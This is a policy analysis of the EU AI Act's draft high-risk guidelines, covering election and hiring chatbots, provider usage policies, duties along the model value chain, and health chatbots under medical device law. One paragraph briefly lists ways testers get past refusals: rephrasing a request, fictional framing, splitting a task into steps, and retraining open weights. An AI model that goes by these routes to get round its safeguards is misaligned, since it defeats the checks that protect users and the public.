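The draft's chapter on elections is the clearest sign that a model's behaviour might also matter. Annex III covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Among these systems, the European Commission includes an application that asks voters about their views and recommends the closest party, and a chatbot that a campaign builds to win support for a candidate.

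General-purpose systems stay out of the high-risk category if they have "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, quotes examples of systems that qualify. One is a chatbot that clearly tells users who ask for voting advice that it cannot give any. Another gives only neutral information, such as how to register and where to find the parties' websites.

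Here the Commission comes close to what Dantas wants, because the chatbot actually has to decline. EPD infers that a general chatbot without such a safeguard can count as a voting-advice tool. EPD welcomes this but finds the point "somewhat buried" and asks the Commission to state the rule openly and explain which safeguards are enough. The inference is plausible, but the Commission's example of an excluded chatbot does not prove that every chatbot without the safeguard is covered.

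Other passages in the same chapter support BSA. The Commission writes that a system must be directed towards electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". It excludes general recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, from the high-risk class without requiring special safeguards, though it grants that they can influence political opinions in practice. Their effect on voters is at least as foreseeable as a chatbot's, so foreseeability alone can't put a system in the class. The difference may be that a chatbot asked how to vote will recommend a party to the person asking, as a voting-advice application does.

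Voting advice is also much easier to decline than most other listed uses, because the question is easy to recognise and few businesses buy a chatbot to answer it. A recruiter, by contrast, can rank candidates by asking for a summary of each CV, then for the years of nursing experience in each, and then for a table sorted by experience. Each request looks like ordinary office work. Refusing only requests that contain the word "rank" would hardly protect anyone, but refusing all of these requests would make the chatbot a bad office assistant.

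### What providers' own policies exclude

Providers restrict uses mainly through acceptable-use policies. The largest companies' policies from 2024 and 2025 exclude fewer uses outright than one might expect from the debate.

| Policy | Hiring and credit | Medicine | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Human review for high-stakes decisions | Human review; a licensed professional for tailored advice | Human review for high-stakes decisions |
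| Google, December 2024 | Human supervision for automated decisions that harm people's rights | Same rule | Not among the named high-risk fields |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Professional review and disclosure of AI in consumer-facing uses | Same rule | Ban on helping to attack it |
| Meta, for its Llama 4 models, April 2025 | Ban on unlawful discrimination | Ban on unlicensed practice | Ban on using the models to operate it |

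Only Meta's rule on infrastructure prohibits a whole field of use, and Meta can't monitor how people use these models because it publishes their weights. Most of the other rules allow high-risk uses if a person checks the result. Anthropic's policy, for example, lists résumé screening and hiring tools among the uses that need professional review.

Under the draft guidelines, a condition of this kind would not keep a system out of the high-risk class, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. CDT Europe wants the Commission to be stricter, since people often trust an AI system's answer too readily when they are supposed to be checking it. The policies might even count against the providers, because the definition of intended purpose includes "conditions of use" and a rule about how to screen résumés responsibly looks very much like one. A provider could reply that it wrote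 the rule for firms that build their own hiring tools through the API, which would be the providers of those tools anyway. That answer is reasonable for the API but not for a chatbot that employers use directly.

According to DLA Piper, many general-purpose providers explicitly promote their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. The firm gives no names or examples, so its remark is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Not all such advertising concerns a high-risk use. Choosing whom to interview is high-risk, but turning a manager's list of requirements into a job description is not. An authority would therefore have to look at what the advertisements show people doing.

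Companies have a reason to prefer setting conditions on high-risk uses to banning them, since customers will pay to use models in hiring, lending and medicine. Under paragraph 12, companies would have to choose between earning that income and avoiding the high-risk duties.

### How well exclusions work

BSA's claim that providers can't see how customers use their systems is only partly true. A provider may have little access to a large business customer's data, and none if the customer runs the model on its own machines. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies that sort large samples of conversations by task, so they can estimate how often people ask a chatbot for help with hiring.

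Providers close accounts for breaking their rules. Their public reports on misuse mostly concern hacking, fraud and political influence operations, and there seems to be no public case of a provider cutting off an employer for ranking applicants. Such violations would be hard to detect. If the policy allows ranking with human review, the provider would need to know whether the recruiter read the CVs herself, and the conversation is unlikely to reveal that.

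Training a model to refuse is more direct, but refusals are not fully reliable. Testers have repeatedly got models to give forbidden answers by rephrasing a request, inventing a fictional setting or splitting a task into harmless-looking steps. Dantas's statement that nobody can get bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT is therefore too strong. Models also refuse some harmless questions. If a model's weights are published, a user can retrain it until it stops refusing.

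These failures matter less for hiring than for weapons. One person who gets around a safeguard against making a virus could do enormous harm, while a safeguard against ranking applicants would be useful if it stopped most employers. The employer with forty CVs is probably just in a hurry, and he might well read them himself if the chatbot told him that it doesn't choose between job applicants and explained why. The Commission's phrase "sufficient safeguards" could cover a safeguard that stops most employers but not all.

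No authority has yet had to decide what is sufficient to exclude high-risk uses, because the rules for listed high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027. Each provider will then classify its own system, and national authorities or the AI Office will check only some of these classifications. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter concerns the most capable models, but the groups' proposed remedy, more capacity to verify companies' claims, would be just as useful here. An official can read a company's website in an afternoon, but checking whether its chatbot reliably declines to rank applicants takes extensive testing in many languages, repeated after each update.

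### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An exclusion can also fail because a customer refuses to accept it. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. PYMNTS's *Bessent, Powell Summon Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reported on 10 April that a federal appeals court had declined that week to pause the designation while the case continued.

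The case has no direct bearing on paragraph 12, since the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. But Anthropic kept its exclusions at the risk of serious commercial harm, which shows that a provider can mean what it writes in a usage policy. A smaller company, or one that cared less about the particular exclusion, might have dropped it under pressure from such a powerful customer.

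The Commission's approach has an advantage over BSA's July proposal. Paragraph 12 does not require providers to exclude any use. But if a large employer persuaded a provider to drop its ban on using the system for hiring, the provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Under BSA's proposal, it could drop the ban and still avoid those requirements by stating that it had not designed the system specifically for hiring.

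### The final guidelines

The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. It had apparently not done so by early December, and Uuk's 24 November round-up of news about the Act mentions no final version, so paragraph 12 is still a draft. Even the final text will not bind the courts, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

BSA, DIHK and EPD disagree about how many systems should be high-risk, but all three have asked the Commission to explain more precisely what a provider must do to keep a system out of that class. The most useful addition would be a hiring example, to match the one on elections, showing whether a general office assistant is high-risk if its provider forbids ranking applicants in all of its documentation but the assistant still does it on request.

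## How duties pass from model maker to deployer, and whether deployers can meet them

From December 2027, the AI Act will require a firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants to show that the tool is accurate, that its data are suitable and that the firm has checked for bias. But the firm didn't train the model behind the tool, and it won't see most of what employers do with the tool. The Act gives each company in the chain its own duties and requires companies upstream to help those downstream.

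| Company | Legal role | Main duties | What it knows least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Provider of the model | Inform and assist firms that build on the model | Who is applying for which jobs |
| Software firm | Provider of the high-risk system | Manage risks, test and document the tool, assess its conformity, monitor it after sale | How the laboratory trained and tested the model |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, oversee the tool, keep logs, inform applicants | How the tool and the model work |

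The software firm has by far the most to do. For a hiring tool, it carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. Since August 2025, the laboratory has had to give information to firms that build on its model.

### Building a new product or repurposing an old one

People often confuse two ways a company can become the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm is a provider from the start under the ordinary definition in Article 3, because it developed a new system, gave it a purpose and sells it under its own name. The laboratory was never the provider of the ranking tool, because it supplied only a part.

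An employer can also turn someone else's finished product into a high-risk system. Suppose it buys a general chatbot that is not classed as high-risk and sets it up to score every job application. Under the amended Article 25(1)(c), reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The employer then has a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

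This rule covers systems, including general-purpose ones, but not models. A firm that builds a product on a model's API isn't changing the purpose of an existing system, so it should seek help under the rules on models and supplier contracts. The employer with the chatbot should seek help from the chatbot's provider.

Article 25(1) also covers rebranding and substantial changes to systems that are already high-risk. A recruitment agency that sells the ranking tool under its own brand becomes its provider, although a contract can leave the obligations with the software firm. A customer that rebuilds the scoring part also becomes the provider.

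It is less clear how much an employer has to do to "modify" a purpose. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would probably be enough. But the Act defines intended purpose by what a provider states, and a recruiter who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot one afternoon has not stated a purpose. The case for modification would be much clearer if the employer's written procedures told recruiters to draw up shortlists with the chatbot.

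### What the first provider still owes

Once the employer has taken over as provider, the chatbot's original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, though it remains responsible for the chatbot it sells to everyone else. Under Article 25(2), the original provider must cooperate closely with the employer and provide the information, technical access and other help the employer needs to comply.

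The original Act left the content of this duty rather vague. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, specifies that the first provider's duty includes, where relevant, handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. For example, a provider that knows its chatbot tends to favour whichever CVs come first in a long list would have to tell the employer.

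The provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Banning the chatbot's use for hiring can therefore relieve the provider of the duty to help an employer who ignores the ban. It can also keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class, if the ban meets the conditions in paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines. An employer who ignores the ban still becomes a provider itself, but without the documents it would need to comply. This is harsh, but it gives employers a good reason to buy a product made for hiring.

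### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

The software firm might want to fine-tune the model (train it further) on old job applications. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a firm becomes a model provider itself if its further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A firm that fine-tunes this model would become a model provider at a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would require nearly 5 trillion tokens of further training. A fine-tune of 10²⁰ operations is 20,000 times too small. It is enough for about 240 million tokens, or 240,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each.

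Laboratories often keep their training compute secret. If a firm can't know or estimate the figure, its cutoff is instead a third of the threshold for the model's class. That threshold is 10²³ for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. In this example the cutoff would fall to about 3.3 × 10²², still some 330 times the compute used for the fine-tune. A firm that did cross the cutoff would have to document only its own changes and new training data.

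The one-third rule does not affect whether the finished product is high-risk. The software firm's fine-tune is far too small to make the firm a model provider, but it is still the provider of a high-risk hiring tool. A small fine-tune can also do considerable damage, because a few thousand past hiring decisions may be enough to teach a model an employer's old prejudices with very little compute. The Act addresses this through Article 10's data rules for high-risk systems, which would cover the job applications the firm used for training.

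### What the laboratory must tell the software firm

Article 53(1)(b) requires the laboratory to give information to firms that intend to build on its model, and Annex XII lists the minimum. The laboratory must describe the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, and its acceptable-use policy, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. It must explain how to integrate the model, which inputs and outputs the model handles and how long they can be. It must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated them.

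The list is useful for getting a product to work, but less useful for showing that the product treats applicants fairly. It doesn't include test results or error rates for different groups of people. The Act's reference to methods for detecting bias is in Annex XI, which covers documentation for the authorities, not for downstream firms.

But Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the information to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to meet their own obligations. A software firm could reasonably rely on this to ask for bias tests. Laboratories that signed the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice have promised to answer necessary further questions from such firms, normally within 14 days.

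Schnurr proposes what a supplier might share for each high-risk requirement. For accuracy, this includes the model's average performance, how much performance varies over time and between contexts, and what lowers it. For data governance, it includes known gaps in the data and the results of any bias assessments. He regards the Code's documentation template as a starting point, since it applies to every general-purpose model and high-risk uses may need more.

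Laboratories have some good reasons to withhold information, since competitors could use detailed performance figures and attackers could use a list of weaknesses. Schnurr suggests that laboratories publish general facts, share sensitive ones under confidentiality agreements and show the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party. The last option would need further guidance, because the Act describes the duty as helping the provider of the high-risk system, and that provider wouldn't learn what to fix if only a regulator saw the information.

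### Supplier contracts

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing what information, access and help the provider will get. The suppliers must give enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final Omnibus made both changes, adding "AI model" to the list of supplies in Article 25(4) and making breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Models were probably covered already, since the Act's recitals describe them as components of AI systems, but a laboratory can no longer argue that they fall outside the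 duties.

Both companies have a duty to make a written agreement. If a laboratory ignores a small firm's emails, the firm could itself be in breach for lacking one. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms, which the firm could at least refer to.

Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source suppliers, unless they supply general-purpose models. A laboratory that publishes an open-source model without systemic risk doesn't have to provide the Annex XII information, but it therefore appears to need a written agreement with every firm that puts the model into a high-risk system. Thousands of firms might download the model without ever contacting the laboratory, so it is hard to see how this could work, except perhaps through standard terms attached to the licence.

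Longer chains have a similar problem. The software firm might buy its model through a cloud company, or build on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models. Article 25(4) refers to an agreement between the provider and the third party that supplies the part, but the firm can't sign one with a company it has no dealings with and perhaps can't name. Schnurr proposes that each company ask its own supplier for information and pass it along the chain. This seems sensible, because each company already has a contract with its supplier.

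He would also limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. He worries that duties meant for high-risk systems could otherwise spread to ordinary digital services. For example, an AI agent might consult a search engine without the search company knowing that it was contributing to a hiring decision. Most such services are free to use but not open-source, so the open-source exemption doesn't cover them.

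The limit makes sense for the search engine but not for a laboratory whose model does the ranking. If the software firm bought that model through a cloud, the laboratory would owe it nothing under Article 25(4), and the firm would depend on whatever the cloud company had negotiated. Schnurr acknowledges that the provision barely addresses these upstream exchanges. Elsewhere he suggests a better test, under which how much a provider may request depends on how far the part shapes the system's risks. That test would treat the laboratory and the search engine differently whether or not there was a contract.

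The Act contains no such limit, and some of the companies that would gain from one are connected to the paper. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which it appeared, though Schnurr writes in a personal capacity. Microsoft both builds on other companies' models and resells them through its cloud.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, as Article 25(2) already allows for finished systems. The exclusion would not apply if a supplier had a contract concerning the high-risk system and its conduct showed that it knew of and accepted the use. For example, a laboratory couldn't rely on terms banning the use of its model in hiring if its sales staff helped the software firm build a hiring tool.

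### Linked components and agents

A hiring tool often consists of several programs. One extracts qualifications from CVs, another removes duplicate applications and a third scores the candidates. The first two might well qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption if they were sold separately.

Under paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, linked parts count as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to agents that work together, such as when one reads the applications, another looks up the applicants' former employers and a third writes the shortlist. Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The program that removes duplicates could meet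 these conditions, but the one that extracts qualifications could not if the scores depended on its work.

BSA objects that this would turn the developer of a low-risk system into the developer of a high-risk one because of another company's decision. If a firm that ranks job applicants bought CV-reading software from another company, the software's maker could face the high-risk duties without having any control over the ranking.

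Paragraph 75 doesn't have this effect, because it classifies the combined system, and the obvious provider of that system is the firm that combined the parts. Paragraph 90 gives BSA more support. Read literally, it removes the exemption from a component that meets one of the filter's conditions once that component belongs to a complex system of this kind. The component itself would then be high-risk, and its provider would be the company that sells it. But none of the three paragraphs names the company responsible.

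For agents, paragraph 90 is broader still. It removes the exemption from any system that is part of a complex interconnected system, and omits paragraph 75's condition that the linked parts together serve a high-risk purpose. The omission may be careless drafting, since paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which is about the difference between people and companies, evidently by mistake for paragraph 75.

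Even on the literal reading, fewer component makers would be affected than BSA suggests. The filter matters only for systems that already have a listed purpose, so a company selling a program that finds duplicate invoices doesn't need the exemption. The problem does affect a company that sells CV readers to makers of recruitment software. It has to classify its product before selling it, when it may not know whether a customer will build a searchable archive or a ranking tool. If the CV reader is high-risk, the company needs its own quality management system and conformity assessment, whereas a company that is only a supplier needs just a written agreement under Article 25(4).

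BSA wants the Commission to follow Article 25, under which it thinks the downstream company should be solely responsible. The paragraphs BSA cites cover changes to existing systems, but a firm that puts a bought-in part into a new product is already that product's provider under the general definition. The downstream company is responsible either way, which seems right. The Commission could fix most of the problem by stating in one sentence that the provider of the combined system bears the high-risk duties and that component makers owe that provider information and help. BSA's complaint that "material influence" has no reliable boundary would be harder to answer.

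The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which covers the value chain. It announced them on 4 December 2025, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also promises guidance during 2026 on substantial modification and on deployers' duties. The Article 25 guidelines don't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Until they do, software firms and laboratories have to negotiate contracts without knowing how far the duty extends.

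### What the employer must do

An employer that buys the ranking tool doesn't need to understand the model. Article 26 requires it to follow the software firm's instructions and to have people with suitable training and authority oversee the tool. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the tool and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using it and alert the firm and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

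Most of this is manageable for a company that already has a personnel department. Oversight is harder, because a recruiter who receives a ranking of 300 applicants will find the tool's worst mistakes only by reading the CVs at the bottom. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can in many cases ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This may be harder still, because a language model will readily produce a reason for a low score, and that reason may not be what caused it.

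A small employer also can't detect bias by watching its own results. Suppose the tool selects 15% of men and 10% of equally qualified women. An employer would need about 680 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An employer with forty CVs would see nothing unusual. The software firm could spot the pattern across hundreds of customers, but only if those customers sent it their results.

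To check for some kinds of bias, the employer needs information that data protection law normally restricts, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers and to providers of models and other systems, where it is strictly necessary. But nobody may pass the data to other parties, so employers can't share applicants' ethnicity records with the software firm, though they may be able to share totals that don't identify anyone.

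Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that score people's credit or price life and health insurance. A city council that uses a tool to rank job applicants would therefore have to do an assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it ranked ten times as many applicants.

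The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments and requires the AI Office to provide a template for the questionnaire. The European Commission invites comments on a first version in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A template will save the council time, but the council will still depend on the software firm for much of what it writes about possible harm.

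### Whether the information reaches those who need it

Public information about models is incomplete and uneven. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition the average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and what happens after release.

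The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't show that every developer became more secretive. The index also measures only public disclosure, and a developer may tell a paying customer more. But a small software firm often has little information beyond the public documents, and it needs to know about the training data when it looks for the source of a bias.

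Large customers don't seem to get much better information than small ones, since most of the financial firms in the Bank of England's survey relied on their suppliers' assurances and contracts. But a bank can at least threaten to switch suppliers, while a recruitment start-up that spends a few hundred euros a month on an API will probably have to accept the model maker's standard terms.

Those terms have tended to favour the laboratories. Lilian Edwards and colleagues examined the terms of generative AI services in early 2023 and found that providers presented themselves as neutral intermediaries and left users with much of the legal risk. Their study is old and covered consumer services too, so it is weak evidence of what a large company can negotiate today, though it does suggest the terms customers get when they can't negotiate.

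Schnurr is more optimistic about the market. Firms with high-risk products have a reason to choose suppliers that help them comply, and laboratories want their business. A laboratory that offered good bias tests for hiring would probably win customers. But he warns that unequal power and information may prevent the parties from settling everything by agreement, and that voluntary cooperation could fail after a serious incident, when it matters most.

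The provider of a high-risk system must, for example, keep the system's automatic logs if they are under its control. When the ranking tool runs on an API, the laboratory holds some of the records, and the software firm typically can't see them. If an applicant complains that the tool misread her CV, the firm may have its own request and the model's answer but no record of what happened in between. Schnurr suggests setting the terms of access to such logs in the contract, with safeguards for trade secrets.

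### What compliance costs

In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. That same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that a small company with one high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000.

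Most of the difference comes from the quality management system, the internal procedures for keeping a product compliant. The study behind the Commission's figures estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting it up. Many medical device makers already have one, but a small recruitment software firm may well not.

These estimates predate ChatGPT and don't fit today's chain of model makers and deployers very well. A firm that builds on a laboratory's model saves the cost of training one, but it has to spend more on testing a product whose main part it can't inspect. The Omnibus should lower some costs by letting small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies use a simplified form for technical documentation. It also lets many small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of their quality management systems.

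The number of customers matters as much as the total cost. A quality management system that costs €300,000 comes to €300 per customer for a firm with 1,000 customers, but €30,000 for a firm with ten. An employer that becomes a provider by repurposing a chatbot for its own use bears the full cost itself. Hardly any employer would choose this if it understood the rules, so Article 25(1)(c) will probably apply mainly to employers that don't know they have become providers.

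### When the model changes after the assessment

The software firm tests its tool with one version of the model, and the laboratory may later replace that version. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime and found that its accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Part of the drop came from the model no longer working step by step when asked to, so it hadn't necessarily become worse at arithmetic. But a product that relied on the old behaviour would still have failed.

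Under the Act, the firm needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The firm could plan for updates by keeping a fixed set of test CVs and running every new version on them before release. An update that passed would then probably not count as a substantial modification. The firm can do this only if it knows about the update in advance.

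Schnurr thinks suppliers should announce relevant changes without being asked, since a firm can't ask about an update it hasn't heard of. Information should also go from deployers back to suppliers. If one hiring tool starts rejecting everyone with a gap in their CV, the model's maker needs to know so that it can warn other firms using the same model.

Laboratories commonly let business customers stay on a dated version for a while, which solves the problem until they retire it. Tools sold before December 2027 stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, and the Omnibus doesn't settle whether replacing a retired model is such a change. If it is, the laboratory's retirement schedule will determine when many software firms' high-risk duties begin. If it isn't, a firm could move an old ranking tool from one model to the next for years without having to meet the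 high-risk requirements.

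## Health advice from general chatbots and the medical device category

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't yet bind any hiring tool, but medical device law already applies to health software. Whether that law covers a product depends mainly on the maker's stated purpose, so health is an early test of whether a stated purpose matches how people use a general-purpose model.

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, reported in June that 29% of US adults used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. Health care providers are still a far more common source. In a Pew Research Center survey described by PBS, about 20% of adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with about 85% from providers.

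### How software becomes a medical device

In the EU, whether software is a medical device depends on the intended purpose its manufacturer declares, and regulators can check that declaration. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory if its maker sells it for ice lollies but a medical device if its maker sells it for holding down a patient's tongue. A recital of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it, and software for lifestyle and well-being.

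The MDR's Rule 11 then classifies medical software by the harm an error could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence, a quality management system and a review by an independent body, and the software is also high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. A chatbot sold to tell people whether their chest pain is a heart attack would probably be in Class III.

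British law also defines a medical device by the manufacturer's intended purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied this test to language models in a 2023 blog post. It considered a model unlikely to be a device if the developer intended it only for general purposes and made no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer adapted it for medical use.

In the US, a medical device is a product intended for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can look beyond the maker's advertising to determine a product's intended use. According to *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a Petrie-Flom Center essay by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, the evidence can include the product's design and what the maker knows about how customers use it.

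Congress has excluded software from the medical device category if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also chooses not to regulate many low-risk wellness products. According to the National Law Review, since January 2026 these have included products that measure blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation, if they meet certain criteria. A chatbot can leave the wellness category within one conversation, for example by moving from tips for sleeping better to telling a user that her new tablets are probably causing her palpitations.

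### The American exemption for decision support

Congress also excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To fall outside the device definition, the software must meet all four criteria explained in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued this non-binding guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January.

| Criterion | What the software must be intended to do | A use that would not fit |
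|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Work without medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as continuous glucose readings | Assessing a photo of a mole |
| Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines | Relying on a source that nobody has verified |
| User | Support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgement | Advising a patient directly |
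| Basis | Let the professional review the basis for the advice, so that she does not rely mainly on the software | Advising in an emergency, when she has no time to check |

The FDA relaxed its approach to the third criterion in 2026. It previously treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend a single antibiotic to a doctor based on a patient's symptoms and history. Software that predicts the risk of future heart problems can qualify too, but software that predicts them within the next 24 hours remains a device.

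None of this exempts software that advises the public. The FDA states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the agency may choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk products. Software that gives the same advice about an antibiotic can therefore be exempt if its maker intends it for doctors but regulated if it is intended for patients. This distinction is reasonable because doctors are much better able to notice a mistake.

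*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that generative language models fail the fourth criterion even when doctors use them. A model's written explanation is not a record of how it reached its answer, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. However, the FDA recommends only a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation studies, along with the relevant facts about the patient, rather than a full record of the software's reasoning. The maker of a narrow tool could provide this, but the maker of a general chatbot would have to describe validation studies for nearly every disease.

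### Health products launched in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI says the product will help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and think about wellness. According to the Petrie-Flom essay, OpenAI describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

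OpenAI has also described the product in terms that are harder to separate from medicine. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it can "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Deciding how urgently a patient needs care is triage, which nurses and doctors do in emergency departments.

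Other companies launched similar products. In January, Anthropic began letting some subscribers connect their health records to Claude, so that it could summarise their medical history, explain results and suggest questions for a doctor. Amazon's Health AI is tied to a health care provider, which other laws already regulate.

A chatbot that explains a term on a lab report isn't making a diagnosis, just as a medical dictionary isn't. But in their analysis of a planned chatbot for stroke survivors, Marsfeldt and colleagues found that a health chatbot can move from general information to medical advice as its answers become more personal. The designers of the stroke chatbot can decide how personal its answers are, but users of a general chatbot have much of that control because they can describe their symptoms and ask what is wrong.

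### Whether models stay within the exemption

In 2025, Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether instructions could keep general models within the American exemption from device regulation. Weissman explains in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* that they gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 one or more examples of answers that the FDA would not treat as coming from a device. They wrote to the models as a clinician would, describing a case, asking for advice and asking again as the patient's condition changed. They ran each test five times because the models' answers varied.

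Both models still gave device-like advice across a wide range of medical settings, especially in emergencies. In a likely cardiac arrest, they recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, both of which a bystander could do. But they also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter.

The experiment used the FDA's earlier guidance, so the agency might now tolerate some of the single recommendations, though it still treats advice for time-critical emergencies as a device function. Both models are old, and a company could train a model to stay within limits instead of only giving it examples. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that stating a model's purpose, even to the model itself, doesn't ensure that the model keeps to it.

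### How well the public does with chatbot advice

A model can contain a lot of medical knowledge and still be little help to a patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios written by doctors, named possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

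Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming one. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. The models made mistakes too. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models' results on medical exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how badly people would do. A regulator that tested only the model would therefore have missed the problem, which supports device law's focus on the finished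 product.

These participants were acting out scenarios with models from 2024. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Google researchers, looked at people with real symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate.

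For 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional, doctors also read the conversations and wrote their own lists. The AI's list alone contained the right diagnosis about 2.6 times as often as the doctor's list alone did. This suggests that better design could fix much of what went wrong in the British study. It doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a visit to the doctor, because the doctors couldn't examine the patients or ask them questions.

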